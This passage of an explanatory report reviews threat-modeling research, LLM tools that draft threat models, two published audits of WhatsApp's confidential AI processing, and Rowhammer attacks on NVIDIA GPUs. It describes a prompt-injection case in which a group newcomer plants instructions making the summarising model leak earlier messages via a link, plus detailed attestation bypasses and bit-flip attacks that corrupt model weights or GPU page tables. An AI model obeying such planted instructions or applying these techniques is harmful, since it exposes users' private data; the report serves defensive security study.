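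The element group's low precision overstates how poorly it did. Mbaka and Tuma marked any entry without a description as wrong, even when the student had matched a suitable threat to the right element. One pair also produced 63 of the group's 135 wrong entries. Without that pair, the average falls from 11.25 wrong entries per pair to about 6.5.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, asked 98 students in two countries to tell real threats from fabricated ones. When students already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components, adding a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they did this. The result applies to checking threats that have already been listed, and doesn't show whether the diagram helps people find them.

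Professionals may do better than students. Mbaka and Tuma mention a field study in which 25 practitioners were very accurate with another method, Center of Gravity. Practitioners also usually know the system they are modeling, while the students had only read about theirs. But Scandariato and colleagues note that their students had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners reportedly had no more than two hours.

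### Threat modeling at work

*State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, a community report from Threat Modeling Connect, draws on input from more than 60 organisations. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, 88 per cent of the survey's respondents said STRIDE was part of their company's strategy. People who answer a survey about threat modeling are probably keener on it than most, so the figure may overstate how common structured threat modeling is.

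*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) is based on interviews with 26 people, 17 of whom described threat modeling as their way of working out which security features they needed. Most used a lightweight approach instead of a formal one such as STRIDE. The five who mentioned formal methods worked in regulated fields such as cars and medical devices.

Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, interviewed 25 open-source developers, almost all of whom modeled threats ad hoc. Typically, a developer kept a mental list of common threats and went through it when a new feature seemed risky. Many of the developers were volunteers with little time, and few were security experts. They often recorded threats one by one in an issue tracker, so nobody had a view of the whole system.

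The interviewees needed some experience of looking for threats or some knowledge of a method, so an average project may do even less. This matters for AI workloads because serving frameworks such as vLLM are open source. But a company that pays its own developers to work on a framework may be more systematic.

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people from seven large organisations in critical sectors for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. All of them thought threat modeling was important, partly because it teaches developers to think about security. Most would rather persuade teams to do it than force them, since compulsory threat modeling tends to become box-ticking.

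Following up on the results was harder. The development team was usually responsible for this, and follow-up depended on the team and its product owner's priorities. Penetration testers often found problems that the team had already identified but never fixed. A good list of threats therefore doesn't ensure that the problems get fixed, and classroom experiments can't measure whether they do because the experiments end when the students hand in their lists.

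The Dutch sessions usually included developers, a product owner, an architect and someone from the security team, but rarely operations staff or incident responders. Operations staff are likely to know the most about an AI server's driver versions, firmware updates and management network, so a similar session without them could easily miss those layers.

The sponsor, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, supplied the first contacts, and every participant had a security role, so the interviews are better evidence of the difficulties that even committed organisations face than of how common the practice is. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) summarises an earlier study that identified 21 challenges in five agile projects at one company.

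Kaur and colleagues cite observational studies in which security experts and decision-makers also departed from the textbook order, often thinking of a protection before the risk it was meant to reduce. This may be quick when the problem is familiar, but it seems riskier for a shared GPU, where the usual protections may not cover the threat.

### AI practitioners and the missing hardware

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they perceived the threats. Many of the systems these practitioners ran were simpler than today's language-model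 services, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Both studies concentrated on attacks against models and their data, so they can't show whether practitioners worry about firmware or drivers. People asked about poisoned training data are unlikely to mention the BMC. In an earlier interview study, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. The practitioners also thought about whole workflows, not just single models. That habit is useful for an assessor, but a workflow can still leave out everything below the software.

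*An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* found that interviewees who relied heavily on cloud services limited their threat modeling to checking whether the provider's security features were sufficient. Such a team would check that the provider offers encrypted storage but might never ask who can update the GPU's firmware. Leaving firmware and similar layers to the provider is reasonable only if the provider examines them and tells its customers what it found.

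*Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), which draws on interviews with 11 security experts, does discuss hardware. Five of the experts worked for vehicle integrators or an equipment manufacturer. Their position is more like that of a company building its own servers than that of a cloud tenant, who can't choose the parts or open the case.

The choice of method also affects which AI threats a team records. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applied three methods to the same system. All three flagged denial of service against the same two processes, which ran resource-intensive language-model operations on outside input. The AI threats found with one method were mostly leaks of sensitive information and poisoned data or models. A second method added prompt injection for every process that used generative AI. The third, which has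 its own software and special symbols for AI components, had the broadest coverage. The researchers compared the results with a top-ten list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit software security organisation, so the comparison would not have credited a method for finding a threat to the driver.

### Language models that draft threat models

Experienced threat modelers are scarce, and several groups have built tools that use a language model to draft a list of threats from a description of a system. These tools are hard to score because, as *ThreMoLIA* (2025) notes, there is still no agreed benchmark for threat models.

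*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud, using threat models by human experts as the reference. GPT-4.1 had the best result, with a recall of 98.7 per cent for STRIDE but only 49.9 per cent for MITRE ATT&CK. STRIDE has six categories and the score didn't penalise extra answers, so a model could do well by naming nearly all of them. ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, which makes it a harder test of whether the model understood the design.

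Two other studies from 2025 reported weaker results. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

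A newer test uses flaws that developers deliberately put in their applications, rather than human opinion, as the reference. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared their own GPT-5-based tool with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which uses STRIDE, on two such applications with 70 flaws in total. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

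| Tool and input | Cloud application (7 flaws) | Banking application (63 flaws) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 39 (56%) |
| GPT-5 tool, without extra documentation | 7 | 46 | 53 (76%) |
| GPT-5 tool, best result for each application | 7 | 58 | 65 (93%) |

The middle row gives the fairest comparison. The 93 per cent combines two configurations that used extra project documents for the banking application, while Microsoft's tool had only the diagram and description. The GPT-5 tool still did better. Its best configurations found all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

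Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. Their tool uses a language model to remove invented threats, and they treat the remaining unmatched threats as valid because there is no natural limit to how many threats a threat model can include. That reasoning is fair, but it means that a very long, vague list could score well even though a security team would still have to read it.

The same problem affects any count of invented threats. Zelenskiy and Sadovykh found plausible threats that were missing from their reference, and only someone who knows the system can tell whether these are useful discoveries or convincing mistakes.

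Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked eight small open models to assign STRIDE categories to six threats against 5G mobile networks. Some answers contained categories that don't exist, or explanations that contradicted the chosen category. The larger models generally did better, but not reliably enough for practical use. Extra training on telecoms or security texts gave no consistent benefit. These results matter most to companies that want to run a small model on their own machines to keep their designs private, and they can't be extended to the largest models.

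Using language models as judges makes evaluation cheaper but adds another uncertainty. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that generates attack trees, and a panel of language models gave most of the scores in the tool's evaluation. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6 per cent of ratings. Models from different families can still miss the same errors, which seems likely on subjects with little public documentation, such as closed GPU firmware.

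High scores also don't guarantee that engineers can use the result. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti argue in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a description should fit the particular system, identify the design flaw, propose a protection and explain why the threat matters. Many tests could accept "An attacker may tamper with GPU memory" as a correct answer, but the operator of a shared server couldn't act on it.

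### Applying the results to an AI server

None of these studies covers the whole stack from chip to model code. The exact precision and recall figures depend on the system, the reference list and the people, so they shouldn't be applied to an AI server. The tendency to miss more threats than one invents is more likely to apply, at least for beginners, because an AI server has more layers than a newspaper website and few people understand all of them. The absence of operations staff probably also matters more for an AI server, because much of the risk is in equipment that developers never touch.

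The studies also don't measure whether threat modeling prevented any attacks. That would require following similar systems for years, with and without threat models, and detecting the successful attacks on both. A lack of known attacks wouldn't show that threat modeling worked because, as Kohnfelder and Shostack point out, even a severe flaw can go unnoticed for years if no attacker looks for it.

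A more practical experiment would extend Adamov and colleagues' approach to hardware. Researchers could set up a GPU server with known faults, such as an outdated driver, a misconfigured IOMMU and a management network that tenants can reach. They could then give professional teams and language models the same design documents and record which faults each group anticipated.

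## Audits of complete systems

The security companies Trail of Bits and NCC Group audited the same AI service for Meta in the first half of 2025, before its launch. Both published detailed reports, so readers can check which flaws each team missed.

WhatsApp Private Processing runs language models on private messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but a model needs the plain text to summarise them. Meta therefore runs the models in confidential VMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta claims that not even its own engineers can read the messages there.

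### The service and the two audits

A user taps a button to request a summary of messages, such as the unread ones in a group. The app obtains an anonymous token, which lets Meta limit the number of requests without learning who sent each one. It then encrypts the messages and sends them through a relay, run by the network company Fastly, that removes the phone's internet address. Meta's gateway passes them to a confidential VM called the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator has one VM write the summary and another check that it meets Meta's standards. Each runs on its own machine and GPU.

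The relay and the tokens protect against targeting. An insider who could send one person's requests to a chosen machine would only have to break into that machine. If the insider can't tell whose request is whose, they have to compromise the whole service.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records 12 weeks of work and 28 findings. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into three phases: two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code of the app and the VMs. The six consultants had the source code, internal documents and running machines. They ran the VMs under modified hypervisors, altered the disk images that the host supplies, and fuzzed the interfaces between host and VM by automatically sending many malformed inputs. They later spent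 five working days checking Meta's fixes.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) records 115 person-days of work by specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, describe the work as mainly source-code review, with some tests in development environments. They assessed the service against seven promises that Meta wanted to make to users, such as keeping no messages after a request, and reported 21 findings.

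NCC Group spent nearly twice as much time and listed fewer findings. This is weak evidence of which team did better, because the teams grouped problems into findings differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues put dozens of missing kernel protections into one finding, while Hess and colleagues listed one group of kernel settings as a separate finding.

### Trail of Bits' threat model

Hess and colleagues first wrote a short threat model based on Meta's design documents and conversations with its engineers. They drew on NIST's data-centric guide and a risk assessment method from Mozilla.

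The threat model has two main trust zones. The external zone contains the app, Fastly, the app stores, the chip makers and Cloudflare, a network company that signs records of the approved software. Meta's zone contains the build system, the token service, the gateway, the host machines and the confidential VMs. Each VM is listed separately from its host because it must resist attacks from that host.

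Of the eight kinds of actor, Meta's engineers and contractors have the most power, since between them they can change source code, control releases, administer the hosts and enter the data centres. A Fastly employee can see when encrypted messages pass and how large they are. Even an ordinary WhatsApp user can write unusual messages and time the responses.

Hess and colleagues then listed 15 attack scenarios that the service should withstand and 7 that they excluded. The table pairs some of them.

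| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| A Meta engineer has lasting physical access to the hosts | Someone attacks the chips in Meta's data centres with fault injection or physical measurements |
| A Cloudflare employee approves unauthorised software without help from Meta | Cloudflare and Meta employees do this together |
| An attacker reroutes traffic between the app, Fastly and Meta | A Fastly employee helps someone inside Meta to identify users |
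| Meta engineers put malicious model weights into a VM | A user manipulates the model through prompt injection |
| The host gives a VM the wrong time | AMD or NVIDIA builds a weakness into its hardware or firmware |

The design should hold if one company is dishonest, but it may fail if two work together. The threat model includes an engineer who opens a server and adds a device, but it excludes fault injection, which means disturbing a chip's power or clock to cause an error that an attacker can exploit. This exclusion covers only machines in Meta's data centres, so an engineer could still buy the same AMD processor, attack it at home and bring the stolen key to work. Two of the findings depend on this possibility.

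Excluding prompt injection also affected the results. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered it and found a way to steal messages. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late can't see its earlier messages, but the model may summarise them together with the newcomer's messages for another member. The newcomer could post instructions that make the model hide the earlier messages inside a link in that summary. If the member clicked the link, the messages would go to the newcomer's server. Meta responded by making links in summaries unclickable.

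### Attestation step by step

Before the app sends any messages, it checks that it has reached approved software on genuine AMD hardware. With the flaws repaired, the process works like this:

1. **Measurement.** When a VM starts, a small secure processor inside the AMD chip hashes the VM's initial software, including the boot firmware and the kernel.
2. **Signed report.** The VM creates a key pair for its encrypted connections and asks the secure processor for a signed report. The report contains the measurement and a hash of the VM's public key, which ties the connection to that VM.
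3. **Chip certificate.** The secure processor signs with a key that is unique to the chip. A certificate from AMD confirms that the key belongs to a real AMD processor, and the app has AMD's root key built in to check the certificate.
4. **Firmware version.** The signing key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, and AMD's certificate states that version. The app can therefore reject chips whose firmware has known flaws.
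5. **Nonce.** The app supplies a random number that it uses only once (a nonce), and the report has to include it. A report copied from an earlier connection contains the wrong number.
6. **Transparency log.** The app needs to know whether the measurement belongs to an approved program. Cloudflare signs each approved measurement and publishes it in a log, so that outside researchers can find out which software to inspect.
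7. **GPU attestation.** Each VM that uses a GPU checks a similar report from it against NVIDIA's certificates and expected measurements.

If a check in the app fails, the app closes the connection without sending the messages. The Orchestrator checks the other VMs in much the same way before it forwards anything to them.

### Where the checks failed

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, by Trail of Bits, describes two serious flaws that came from data the measurement didn't cover. The first involved environment variables, settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. One of these variables can make Linux load extra code into the program. Each VM read its variables from a file that the host supplied after the measurement, so a Meta insider could have added code that copied every message. The attestation would still have been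 valid because the approved software had started.

The other flaw involved ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs during start-up. The hypervisor supplied these tables and the measurement didn't cover them, so a hostile hypervisor could describe a fake device whose program read or changed the VM's memory. Hess and colleagues tested this by writing a recognisable value to a chosen address inside a VM. They didn't extract messages, but controlling memory is the difficult part of such an attack.

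The app checked the firmware version using the number in the report, which the chip's firmware writes itself, and didn't compare it with the number in AMD's certificate. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who had taken over old firmware could therefore have claimed to be running the latest version.

The nonce was missing, so an attacker who broke into one VM once could copy its private key and report, then use them to impersonate the service from another computer. Many attacks on confidential VMs are slow, unreliable or conspicuous. Without a nonce, such an attack has to succeed only once, and the attacker can carry it out where it is unlikely to be noticed.

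The attacker didn't need one of Meta's machines either, because the app accepted a certificate for any suitable AMD chip. Hess and colleagues note that signing keys extracted from some chips were already freely available online. An insider who controlled Meta's network could have used one of these keys to set up a false Orchestrator.

Several flaws weakened the transparency log:

- The app didn't check which log a signature came from, so an engineer could have registered malicious software in an unmonitored test log.
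- Signatures never expired, so an insider could have gone back to an old version with a known flaw.
- A VM was supposed to stop if its model files or prompts didn't match the log. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the checking program reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway.
- The hash of a folder of private files left out the file names. Someone could have shown reviewers a harmless arrangement of the files and then renamed them so that the VM used a different file as its model.

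According to Meta's design documents, the VMs collected attestation reports from their GPUs and the Orchestrator checked them. Hess and colleagues found that the VMs in the running system switched on the GPU's confidential mode but neither requested nor verified a report. A malicious device could have posed as a protected GPU, recorded the data and passed it on to a real GPU with its protection off. A threat model based only on the documents would have listed GPU attestation as present.

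Trail of Bits recommends more negative testing, in which engineers supply bad input or make a component misbehave. Ordinary tests would probably have missed most of these flaws, because the service works normally when nobody attacks it. If the system accepts an expired signature or a missing GPU report, only a test that expects a refusal will fail.

### Identifying users through keys and tokens

Other flaws let Meta work out who had sent a request. The app fetched the public key of Meta's gateway from Meta and used it to encrypt each request. An insider could have given one person a unique key and then traced any request encrypted with it to that person, despite Fastly's relay. Fastly now distributes the keys, so Meta can't give each user a different one without Fastly's help.

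The anonymous tokens had a subtler problem. They use an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together or multiply by whole numbers. Everyone knows a starting point *G*. The token server has a secret number *k* and publishes the point *Y* = *kG*. In simplified form, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The app chooses a random value *x* and converts it to a point *H(x)*. It also chooses a random number *r* and sends the server *B* = *H(x)* + *rG*. Adding *rG* hides *H(x)*.
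2. The server multiplies this by its secret number and returns *S* = *kB* = *kH(x)* + *rkG*.
3. The app subtracts *rY*, which equals *rkG*. This leaves *T* = *kH(x)*.
4. Later, the app anonymously presents *x* and a hash of *x* and *T*. The server calculates *kH(x)* for itself and accepts the token if the hash matches.

The server never sees *x* or *T* when it issues the token, so it can't recognise the token later. But the app couldn't check whether *S* was correct, so Meta could have returned a random point to one person and then identified that person's request when its token failed. The server now has to prove that it used the same *k* to produce *S* and *Y*, and the app rejects the token if the proof is wrong.

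### Comparing the two lists

Based on their descriptions, six flaws appear in both lists, and a seventh very probably does. Titles are a poor guide to which findings match. For example, Bakos Lang and colleagues' "Missing Configuration Parameters in Attestation Report" concerns the same file as Trail of Bits' finding on environment variables.

| Flaw | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
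|---|---|---|
| Meta supplied the gateway's key | Meta could give one user a unique key | Same, and Meta could also refuse to serve some users |
| The app trusted the reported firmware version | Old firmware could claim to be new | Same |
| The app accepted any suitable AMD chip | A Meta insider could use a key published online | An attacker would also have to break into Meta's gateway |
| The measurement left out a settings file | The host could run its own code in the VM | The host could change network addresses and ports |
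| The app didn't check the type of log entry | Software in a test log would pass | An attacker could redirect a request to the wrong kind of VM |
| Log signatures didn't expire | An insider could bring back flawed software | Same, and the host could also lie to the VM about the date |
| Message length was visible (probable match) | A malicious model could give very long answers to chosen keywords | An observer could learn something from message sizes |

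Two teams found that the VM loaded the settings file without measuring it, but they rated the risk differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered changes to the network settings that the file was supposed to contain, and rated the risk low. Hess and colleagues realised that an attacker could also put code in the file, and rated it high. Meta addressed both risks by restricting the file to a fixed list of variables with strict limits on their values.

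The teams also assumed different attackers for the flaw involving AMD chips. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that an outsider with a stolen chip key would still have to get past the encryption for Meta's gateway. They found that this layer, which seemed to serve only anonymity, was also the last barrier against a false Orchestrator. Hess and colleagues were mainly concerned with insiders who already control the gateway, and the encryption gives no protection against them.

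Some findings are related but not identical. Hess and colleagues noticed the missing nonce, while Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that the VM replaced its key every five minutes but issued certificates valid for a year. Both flaws affect how long a stolen key remains useful. Meta first cut the certificates' validity to ten minutes, but this was probably not enough. The VM signs its own certificate, and AMD's report covers only the public key inside it, so a thief with the private key could presumably write a new certificate with a later date and reuse the old report. The nonce prevents this by making the old report unusable.

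Only Hess and colleagues reported the flaws involving the ACPI tables, the invalid tokens and the missing file names. Bakos Lang and colleagues alone reported that the app checked Cloudflare's signature only if the server supplied one, so a server running modified software could leave it out. A code comment marked the exception for removal, so Meta's developers already knew about it.

Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that a hostile hypervisor could attach a network card to a VM, which then switched it on automatically. The card had no IP address, but malicious code could still have used it to send data out. Hess and colleagues missed the network card but found other unnecessary connections between the hypervisor and the VM. They recommended a list of permitted devices, which would have dealt with both problems.

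It is less clear whether both teams noticed the missing GPU check. Bakos Lang and colleagues may have found part of the problem, since they recorded missing network links for validating attestation and explained that GPU verification depends on NVIDIA's online service.

The teams' methods probably explain some of the differences. The ACPI flaw is easier to find by experimenting with a modified hypervisor, and the optional signature is easier to find by reading the code. Timing may explain others, because Meta was changing the service throughout both reviews.

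The lists of findings also understate how much the two audits agreed. Bakos Lang and colleagues discussed three other Trail of Bits findings in their text but did not list them as findings. They noted that the service used an older version of the encryption protocol TLS but considered it secure enough. They called for reproducible builds. They also noted that Cloudflare's log lacked the mathematical links between entries that normally make it hard to change past entries.

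### Estimating how many flaws remained

The overlap between the two teams' findings helps give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose seven findings appear in both audits. Trail of Bits then found 7 of NCC Group's 21 flaws, or one third. If its 28 findings are also one third of all the flaws in the system, the total would be 28 × 3 = 84. The two teams found 28 + 21 − 7 = 42 different flaws, so another 42 would remain undiscovered.

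The result is sensitive to the matching:

| Matches counted | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six clear matches | 98 | 43 | 55 |
| Seven, including message length | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Ten, including the three that NCC Group only discussed | 67 | 42 | 25 |

Even this range is unreliable, because the method assumes that both teams searched the same unchanging system and that every flaw was equally easy to find. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, and the teams had different standards for what counted as a finding. Both differences reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. But some flaws are obvious to any expert, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Flaws that are very hard to find may not affect the calculation.

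The remainder would also include many minor points, since 12 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings were only informational. But NCC Group's list clearly matches only four of the eight findings that Trail of Bits rated high. With so little overlap on important flaws, a third team would probably have found more.

### Parts that neither audit covered

Both teams excluded AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and the systems at Fastly and Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues also excluded the software libraries that Meta's code depends on, and Hess and colleagues didn't fully examine the open-source software that ran the models. An attacker with an unknown flaw in the GPU driver could therefore have bypassed everything the auditors checked. The exclusions are understandable, because a few months isn't enough to examine a chip maker's closed code, but they mean that auditors of a "complete" system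 still trust its lowest layers without checking them.

The auditors also identified some risks that they didn't test. One involves the tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens and looks each one up in a table before the model processes it. The place in memory that it reads depends on the text, and a hostile host can observe some of a confidential VM's memory use. Hess and colleagues warned that this might reveal users' messages and recommended further study.

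An audit also covers a system only as it was at the time. Trail of Bits found that the service loaded model weights from a file format that can contain code. Meta responded by switching to vLLM to run models, and NCC Group noted that the weights now used a safer format. These changes removed the flaw but added a large new program to the system. Trail of Bits' later review covered particular fixes, not the whole system, so it doesn't show that vLLM as a whole was safe in this setting.

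Outsiders also can't confirm that the audited source code matches the software Meta runs. Meta publishes the VM images that handle users' data, but researchers couldn't rebuild them from public source code at the time of the final report. Hess and colleagues warned that changing a single instruction in one program might be enough to add a backdoor. Attestation would show that the VM was running the published image, but researchers would still have to find the change in it.

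The positive results need the same caution. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or that the service kept them afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues also found that the service didn't store them. These results are useful because they come from experts with access to internal code, but they depend on where the experts looked and how long they had. A time-limited audit can show that a particular flaw exists or that a particular repair works, but it can't rule out other flaws, and both teams say that their reviews weren't exhaustive.

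### Google's Private AI Compute

NCC Group also reviewed a similar service from Google, Private AI Compute, in phases between April and September 2025. The service runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google likewise promises that its staff can't read users' data.

The best-known finding was a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. NCC Group found that it could identify a user under certain conditions. A relay can remove the address from a message, but if it forwards messages promptly, someone watching both sides may be able to use timing to match incoming and outgoing messages. Google considered the risk low because many people use the service at once, which makes the matching harder.

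WhatsApp's relay has a related weakness. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that Fastly and Meta could identify users by comparing the timing and volume of their traffic. Hess and colleagues excluded cooperation between the two companies from their threat model, so one audit could report a kind of weakness that another rules out by assumption.

NCC Group also found three flaws in Google's attestation, which could have let an attacker interrupt the service or interfere with its protocols. It concluded that the design strongly protects against individual malicious insiders, but not if Google as a company decided to bypass it, since Google controls the hardware and the central management system. Meta relies on AMD for its processors, Fastly for its relay and Cloudflare for its log, so it would need an accomplice or an unknown flaw to bypass its own protections.

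## Laboratory attacks that change bits in GPU memory

Neither team of WhatsApp auditors tested whether GPU memory reliably keeps the data that programs store in it. In 2025, university researchers began publishing such tests, which used Rowhammer attacks. They found that four assumptions each failed on at least one card: that GPUs are too slow for Rowhammer, that a few wrong bits can only damage data, that the IOMMU protects the host from a hijacked GPU, and that error correction repairs the changed bits.

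### How Rowhammer changes a bit

Main memory and GPU memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read any part of a row, the chip has to activate the whole row and copy it into a buffer. The charge leaks away by itself, so the memory controller refreshes every row many times a second.

Activating a row makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. One activation is harmless, but thousands before the next refresh can drain a neighbouring cell so far that it reads as the opposite value, which is called a bit flip. The attacker reads only its own rows, so the checks that stop programs from writing to each other's memory don't stop the attack.

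Shrinking memory cells has made the attack easier. *GDDRHammer* cites earlier tests in which the first bit flips took about 139,000 activations in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a defence inside the memory chip that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also hammer decoy rows to use up its tracking capacity.

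### Were GPUs too slow?

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains why GPUs looked like difficult targets. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how addresses map to memory rows, so an attacker doesn't know which rows are neighbours. A read from GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU. GPU memory also refreshes more often, and its built-in defences were undocumented.

The team tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out and that uses GDDR6 graphics memory. They found rows in the same bank by timing pairs of reads. A bank can have only one row open at a time, so two reads from different rows in the same bank take longer.

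Activating memory rows fast enough was the harder problem. A program that makes one read at a time can activate rows about 106,000 times in 32 milliseconds. Spread over 24 rows, most of them decoys, that is only about 4,400 activations per row, while the card's most vulnerable bits needed about 12,300 to flip.

But GPUs can run thousands of threads at once, so the team spread the reads over many of them to keep the memory busy almost all the time. They also synchronized the pattern with the card's refresh commands, which occur about 16,000 times in each 23-millisecond refresh period. Activating each of the 24 rows once between commands gave every row about 16,000 activations per period, which was enough for the attack.

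The attack produced eight bit flips in four memory banks after about 30 hours of hammering per bank. Patterns with 16 rows or fewer produced none, which suggests that the chip's defence can track 16 rows. The same tests produced no flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or a laptop RTX 3080.

### One changed bit in a model

Eight flips in five days sounds harmless, but some bits matter far more than others. The models in the experiment stored each weight as a 16-bit number with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is

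(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1,024).

For 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping its top bit changes it to 30:

```
          sign  exponent  fraction
before      0     01110   0000000000    2^(14-15) = 0.5
after       0     11110   0000000000    2^(30-15) = 32,768
```

The weight is now 65,536 times as large and can dominate everything the model calculates from it. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

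Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and either one reduced the accuracy of all five models to 0.12 per cent or less. ResNet50, for example, fell from 80.26 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. A random guess among the 1,000 possible labels would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

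These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with the model at a different place in memory. But with one of the damaging flips, the models lost more than 99 per cent of their accuracy on average after only eight attempts.

The team didn't test language models, many of which use bfloat16, another 16-bit format with its top exponent bit in the same position. The same flip in bfloat16 would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38, so similar damage seems likely.

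The attack required the victim and the attacker to share a GPU and a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. Error correction also had to be off. The attacker found a vulnerable location in its own memory, released it and waited for the memory manager to assign it to the victim's model.

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta, introduced in 2017, to Blackwell. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that the risk also depends on the memory device, the platform and the system's settings.

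This protection would have repaired all eight of the bit flips that Lin and colleagues caused. However, they found that it slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent, and the check bits take up about 6 per cent of the memory.

### From a wrong bit to control of the GPU

In April 2026, three groups showed that an attacker who changes a GPU's page tables can do much more than spoil a model. Page tables translate the virtual addresses that programs use into physical locations in memory. Each program has its own tables, which keep it out of other programs' data. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can change them.

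The attack has three main steps:

1. The attacker gets the driver to place some of the attacker's own page tables on a row with a known weak bit.
2. Hammering flips that bit in an entry, so the entry now points to a different part of memory.
3. The attacker arranges for another of its page tables to be there. It can now edit this table like ordinary data, and so give itself access to any location in GPU memory.

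In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on an A6000 with error correction off. They searched six banks for 21 hours and found 34 flips, nine of them in useful positions. The flip they chose moved an entry's destination by 16 megabytes. Corrupting an entry worked in 44 per cent of 50 attempts, and the attacker could repeat this step. After the search, the attack took 17 seconds on average.

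Researchers who had gained control of GPU memory changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell to about 0.1 per cent, while their running time changed by less than 7 per cent. A company that checks its model weights for tampering would not detect this attack, because the weights are unchanged. The researchers also copied a private key from another program's memory, but succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 attempts because the key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond.

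Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from the Ampere generation (2020) and the later Ada generation to see how common the weakness is. Nearly all the RTX A6000s were vulnerable, which makes it unlikely that the first team's result came from a defective card. Hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row raised the average number of bit flips per bank to 129, compared with two in GPUHammer.

The third attack, GeForge, corrupts a higher level of the page tables. It caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 gaming card and 202 on a workstation card, according to the news report *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

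### Getting past the IOMMU

A GPU page-table entry can also point to the host's main memory, which the GPU reaches by direct memory access. GDDRHammer and GeForge use such entries to read and change the host's memory. An attacker can then become root, the user with full control of the operating system.

Both attacks need the IOMMU to be off, because it would confine the GPU to host memory that the driver has opened to it. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, so many machines probably lack this protection.

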